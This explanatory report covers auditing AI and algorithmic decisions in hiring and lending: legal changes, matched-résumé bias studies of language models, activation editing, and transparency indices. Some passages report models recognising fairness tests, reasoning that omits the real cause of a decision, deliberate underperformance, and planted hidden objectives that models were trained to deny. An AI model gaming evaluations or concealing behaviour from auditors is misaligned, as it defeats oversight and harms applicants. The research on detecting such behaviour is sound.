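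In November 2025, the CFPB proposed amending Regulation B so that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer cover disparate impact. Under that reading, a lender that refused Black applicants far more often than others would have no duty under the Act to use an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, even if it knew of one. Ten months earlier, the bureau's examiners had been building such alternatives to models with more than 1,000 inputs.

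This retreat reduced federal regulators' ability to audit more than any change of model did. They had managed to test complex models, but then gave up the standard they used to decide what to test for. The effect on applicants and researchers is smaller, because they never had the examiners' access. Complexity also makes auditing harder, since a lender with 1,000 inputs has more to test and more trouble choosing accurate reasons for a refusal.

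Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring tools for four years, which preserves the records an auditor would need. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against a discrimination claim.

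According to Duane Morris, the June ruling in Mobley's case allows claims under California law over what Workday itself does in California, even if the applicant lives and applies for jobs elsewhere.

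## Language models that judge people, 2023 to 2026

Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to get records of how Workday's software treats applicants. By contrast, anyone can test how a public language model rates résumés, because the companies behind the best-known models sell access to them. An auditor can send a model thousands of applications that differ only in the name and compare the answers. ProPublica could not do this with COMPAS, because it had only the scores of real people, who differed in many ways besides race.

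Language models are among the easiest models to query, even though their billions of weights make them among the hardest to read. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that AI systems are well suited to audits by query because an auditor can easily repeat a query and the answers show how the system would behave in practice. The answers show this only if the auditor queries the same system that the employer uses.

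### Matched résumés

The method comes from labour economics. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

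In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told 14 language models to act as hiring managers and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a candidate a phone interview. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

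OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 of them and only the Black candidate in 443, so the gap in approval rates was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names, and nine of them favoured Black names. These are some of the results:

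| Model | Release | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant |

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in how companies train them caused it. The evidence for a reversal is weak, because only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024, and they did not examine how any of the models was trained. But the results do show how quickly an audit can go out of date. An employer that tested GPT-3.5-turbo and then switched to GPT-4o-mini would have had a report describing the opposite bias from that of the model it was using. US law also protects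 white applicants, so the gaps in the later models could matter in court too.

### When a model recognises the test

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They used 12 profiles in each field and 40 names that signalled sex and one of four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at a time.

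The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for applicants with Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants on the five-point scale, a difference that was not significant after the correction.

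To test whether their method could detect a gap, the researchers planted gaps in some of the rankings and tried to recover them. They measured a planted gap of half a position as 0.48 positions, but could not reliably tell a gap of a tenth of a position from zero. The method would probably have caught large gaps under these instructions, but it could have missed small ones.

Applicants at the top of the list gained 0.11 positions in the ranking, at least as much as any demographic group gained from applicants' names. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake this order effect for racial bias.

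When four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models always ranked them equal. When later asked the purpose of the request, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The study could not establish whether the models gave equal ranks because they recognised a test or because the applications were otherwise the same. Either way, the ties are weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants, who are never identical.

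To get around this, the researchers mixed strong and weak applications and used names associated with each race equally often at each level of quality. When asked an open question about these disguised requests, the models described only 2% of them as fairness tests.

Unlike a scorecard, which gives a test application the same points as an identical real one, a language model may behave differently when it detects a test, even if its owner does not intend to cheat. This obstacle to auditing comes from the type of model, and disclosing the weights would not remove it.

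An ordinary sampling mistake also nearly misled the researchers. In one part of the study, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to white ones. But the Black names had appeared on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, against 3.39 for the others. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

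Audits of other tasks have found bias against minorities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises an earlier study that used 42 prompt templates to test models' advice. The models gave less favourable advice for people whose names suggested they were women or from a racial minority, and the least favourable advice for Black women. In another study, hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern depended on the prompt, so no single test can show that a model is unbiased in every use.

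### The same model with different instructions

An employer's deployed system includes much more than the public model. The employer or its software supplier writes the instructions, chooses the model version and decides how high a rating an applicant needs. The software may also retrieve documents, such as a description of the company, and add them to each request. Applicants rarely see these instructions, settings or documents.

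*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) measured how much the details in a prompt affect racial gaps when models screen résumés. The researchers warned the models in four different ways not to discriminate. With short instructions, all four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had gaps of about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added Meta's name, a job location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. For one model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

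The table applies those two gaps to 1,000 invented résumés, each submitted once with a white name and once with a Black name. The approval counts are also invented.

| Instructions | Approved with white names | Approved with Black names | Gap | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions with a warning against bias | 500 | 520 | 2 points | 0.96 |
| The same, plus details about the company | 400 | 510 | 11 points | 0.78 |

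An auditor who tested the model with the short instructions would find a ratio well above the four-fifths threshold, but an employer that added the company details would fall below it. The weights are the same in both rows, so an auditor who had all of them would still need the employer's instructions, a page or two of ordinary text, to know which result applied.

An auditor would have to run the employer's exact instructions to find the bias, because reading that text would not reveal it either. When Karvonen and Marks added Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but came back when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity had caused the bias, but deleting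 them made little difference.

These results are from models released in 2025 or earlier. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in newer models, but they used minimal instructions. They tried two rewordings, which did not change the result, but they did not add a long company description. Their study therefore does not show whether newer models would have the same gaps in a realistic setting.

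### Changes that cancel out

An average gap can also miss arbitrary decisions. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of applications, and only the Black candidate gets an interview in 60 pairs and only the white candidate in another 60. The interview rates are equal and the adverse impact ratio is 1.00, although the two candidates got different results in 120 pairs.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly one million summaries of résumés, changing the names to suggest different races and genders. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism varied slightly with the name, mostly in the most extreme summaries. When another model used the summaries to make simulated hiring decisions, the decisions were unstable in both directions rather than consistently worse for one group. If an employer used language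 models in steps like these, an audit that compared only approval rates could miss the instability.

Many changes in Gao and colleagues' data also cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that roughly 2,180 of those pairs favoured the Black candidate and 1,460 favoured the white one.

Some of these differences may be random rather than caused by names. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls random variation, to zero and treated the answers as fixed, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that this setting does not guarantee the same answer every time. If a borderline applicant gets a "yes" on 60% of runs, two identical applications will get different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). An auditor therefore has to submit each application several times to separate the effect of a name from random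 variation, whereas a scorecard needs only one run.

### Reading and editing activations

With the weights, an auditor can also examine what happens inside the model. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. No label says what the numbers mean, but researchers can look for patterns by comparing texts that differ in one respect. Karvonen and Marks used this method to find and neutralise signals of race and gender. For race, it works roughly as follows:

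1. Run the model on many texts about white and Black candidates and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction that separates the groups.
3. Find each group's average position along that direction and take the midpoint.
4. When the model reads a new résumé, move its activations to the midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

The last step uses this formula:

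new activations = old activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose there were only two activations, the direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the groups' average positions were 3 and 1, with a midpoint of 2. A résumé with activations (4, 2) has the position 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. To move it to the midpoint, the edit subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (2.8, 0.4), at position 2. In real models, each list of activations has thousands of numbers, and the researchers made this edit in every layer.

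The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

The models favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those who mentioned Georgetown or Emory. This alone doesn't show that the models were inferring race, because a college also signals location and prestige. But removing the race direction, which the researchers had derived from a separate set of simple scenarios, shrank the college gap too. Queries alone could hardly have provided this evidence that inferences about race contributed to the gap.

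Karvonen and Marks found the gaps by counting yes and no answers, without needing the models' weights. Access to the weights helped them explain and correct the bias. They could not make the same correction in GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because the owners keep those weights secret.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it decides. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

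### Searching for planted flaws

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the inputs a language model accepts. Queries also don't let the auditor study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the questions can prepare for them.

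"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" recommends that auditors have access to a model's weights and activations, with permission to retrain it. It also recommends "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results. An auditor of hiring decisions would need this second kind of access to see the employer's instructions, which can't be recovered from the weights.

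Researchers can test the value of different kinds of access by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that rewarded it during training. They then asked four teams to investigate, with different kinds of access to the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Also in 2025, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found in another experiment that query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed badly on tests.

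Human teams cannot repeat such a search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. Its success rates included these:

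| What the agent could use | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that starts many answers for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that gives the model many pieces of raw text to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that edits activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools for querying the model beat every tool that read or edited its activations. Trying to make models more honest often led them to confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the auditing agent after false leads. Tools that used activations did help with some models, raising the average success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

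An auditor can miss a hidden behaviour by choosing the wrong queries. Some models gave researchers at the AI company Anthropic only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by talking to the models, and reading their activations did not help. It nearly always succeeded on two of these models when it used a tool that made them write the user's messages. In those messages, users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies. An auditor could similarly miss a hiring model's preference for graduates of one college until something suggested testing that college.

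The experiment shows that auditors with access to a model's internals won't necessarily find more faults, but it doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable auditor might make better use of activations. Some of the successful query methods also need controls that a company's public interface may not offer, such as the ability to write the start of the model's answer.

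Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, to audit smaller models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They trained eight models of four types, from logistic regressions to neural networks, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. A flawed copy might underestimate risk for a particular group of patients or reverse the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra could only query the models, and no one told it to look for planted flaws.

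GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits, which took a median of 16 minutes each. It also wrote a simpler approximation of every model. These approximations reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the logistic regressions' predictions, but 94.1% of the variation in the neural networks'. The more complex models were therefore slightly harder to describe. When GPT-6 Astra could also read the weights of two unaltered networks, the share of variation it reproduced for them rose only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

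The audits also produced many dubious findings. The researchers could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed a check the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships between patients' traits and their outcomes in the unaltered models. Only 11% of these held up in data from later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of traits.

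An AI auditor can make it much less work to find flaws by querying a model, but a person or a program still has to check the auditor's reports against the model, and only outcome data can show whether the model is right about patients. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws caught all 24, but they knew which types to look for when they designed it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

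Companies decide how much auditors can learn about a model beyond its answers. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, on 100 indicators of transparency. The indicators cover how a company builds its model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report the results of all three editions:

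| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The averages are not strictly comparable. In 2023 the researchers relied on public information, but in 2024 they let companies publish new information in reports written for the index, and this new information accounted for much of the improvement. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition changed the indicators and made several stricter. The set of companies also changed each time.

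Other evidence suggests that part of the decline was real. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training and no longer did so in 2025, although its overall score was among the highest.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

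Companies that published their models' weights were not necessarily open about anything else. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models but scored only 32 and 26 for transparency. An auditor can run and edit these models but learn little about the data used to train them. Companies generally disclosed little about their training data or about how people used their models after release, so outsiders have no good way to find out how many job applicants or borrowers a particular model has assessed.

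The index measures what companies disclose and does not measure how their models treat people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody has the standardised data needed to track fairness over time.

### Audits of developers and of hiring systems

Governments have begun to require or arrange outside audits of the largest developers. In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any US state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

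Federal deadlines come sooner but depend on voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

These audits examine a developer's safety practices, not decisions about individual people. An auditor could confirm that a developer follows its safety procedures without seeing the instructions an employer gives the developer's model or the applicants the model rejects.

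The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. Verma and colleagues list the resulting duties, which include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and logs, and assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. In some cases, an independent organisation appointed by a member state carries out the assessment. The Act also calls for explainability, but Verma and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify techniques for achieving this in an audit.
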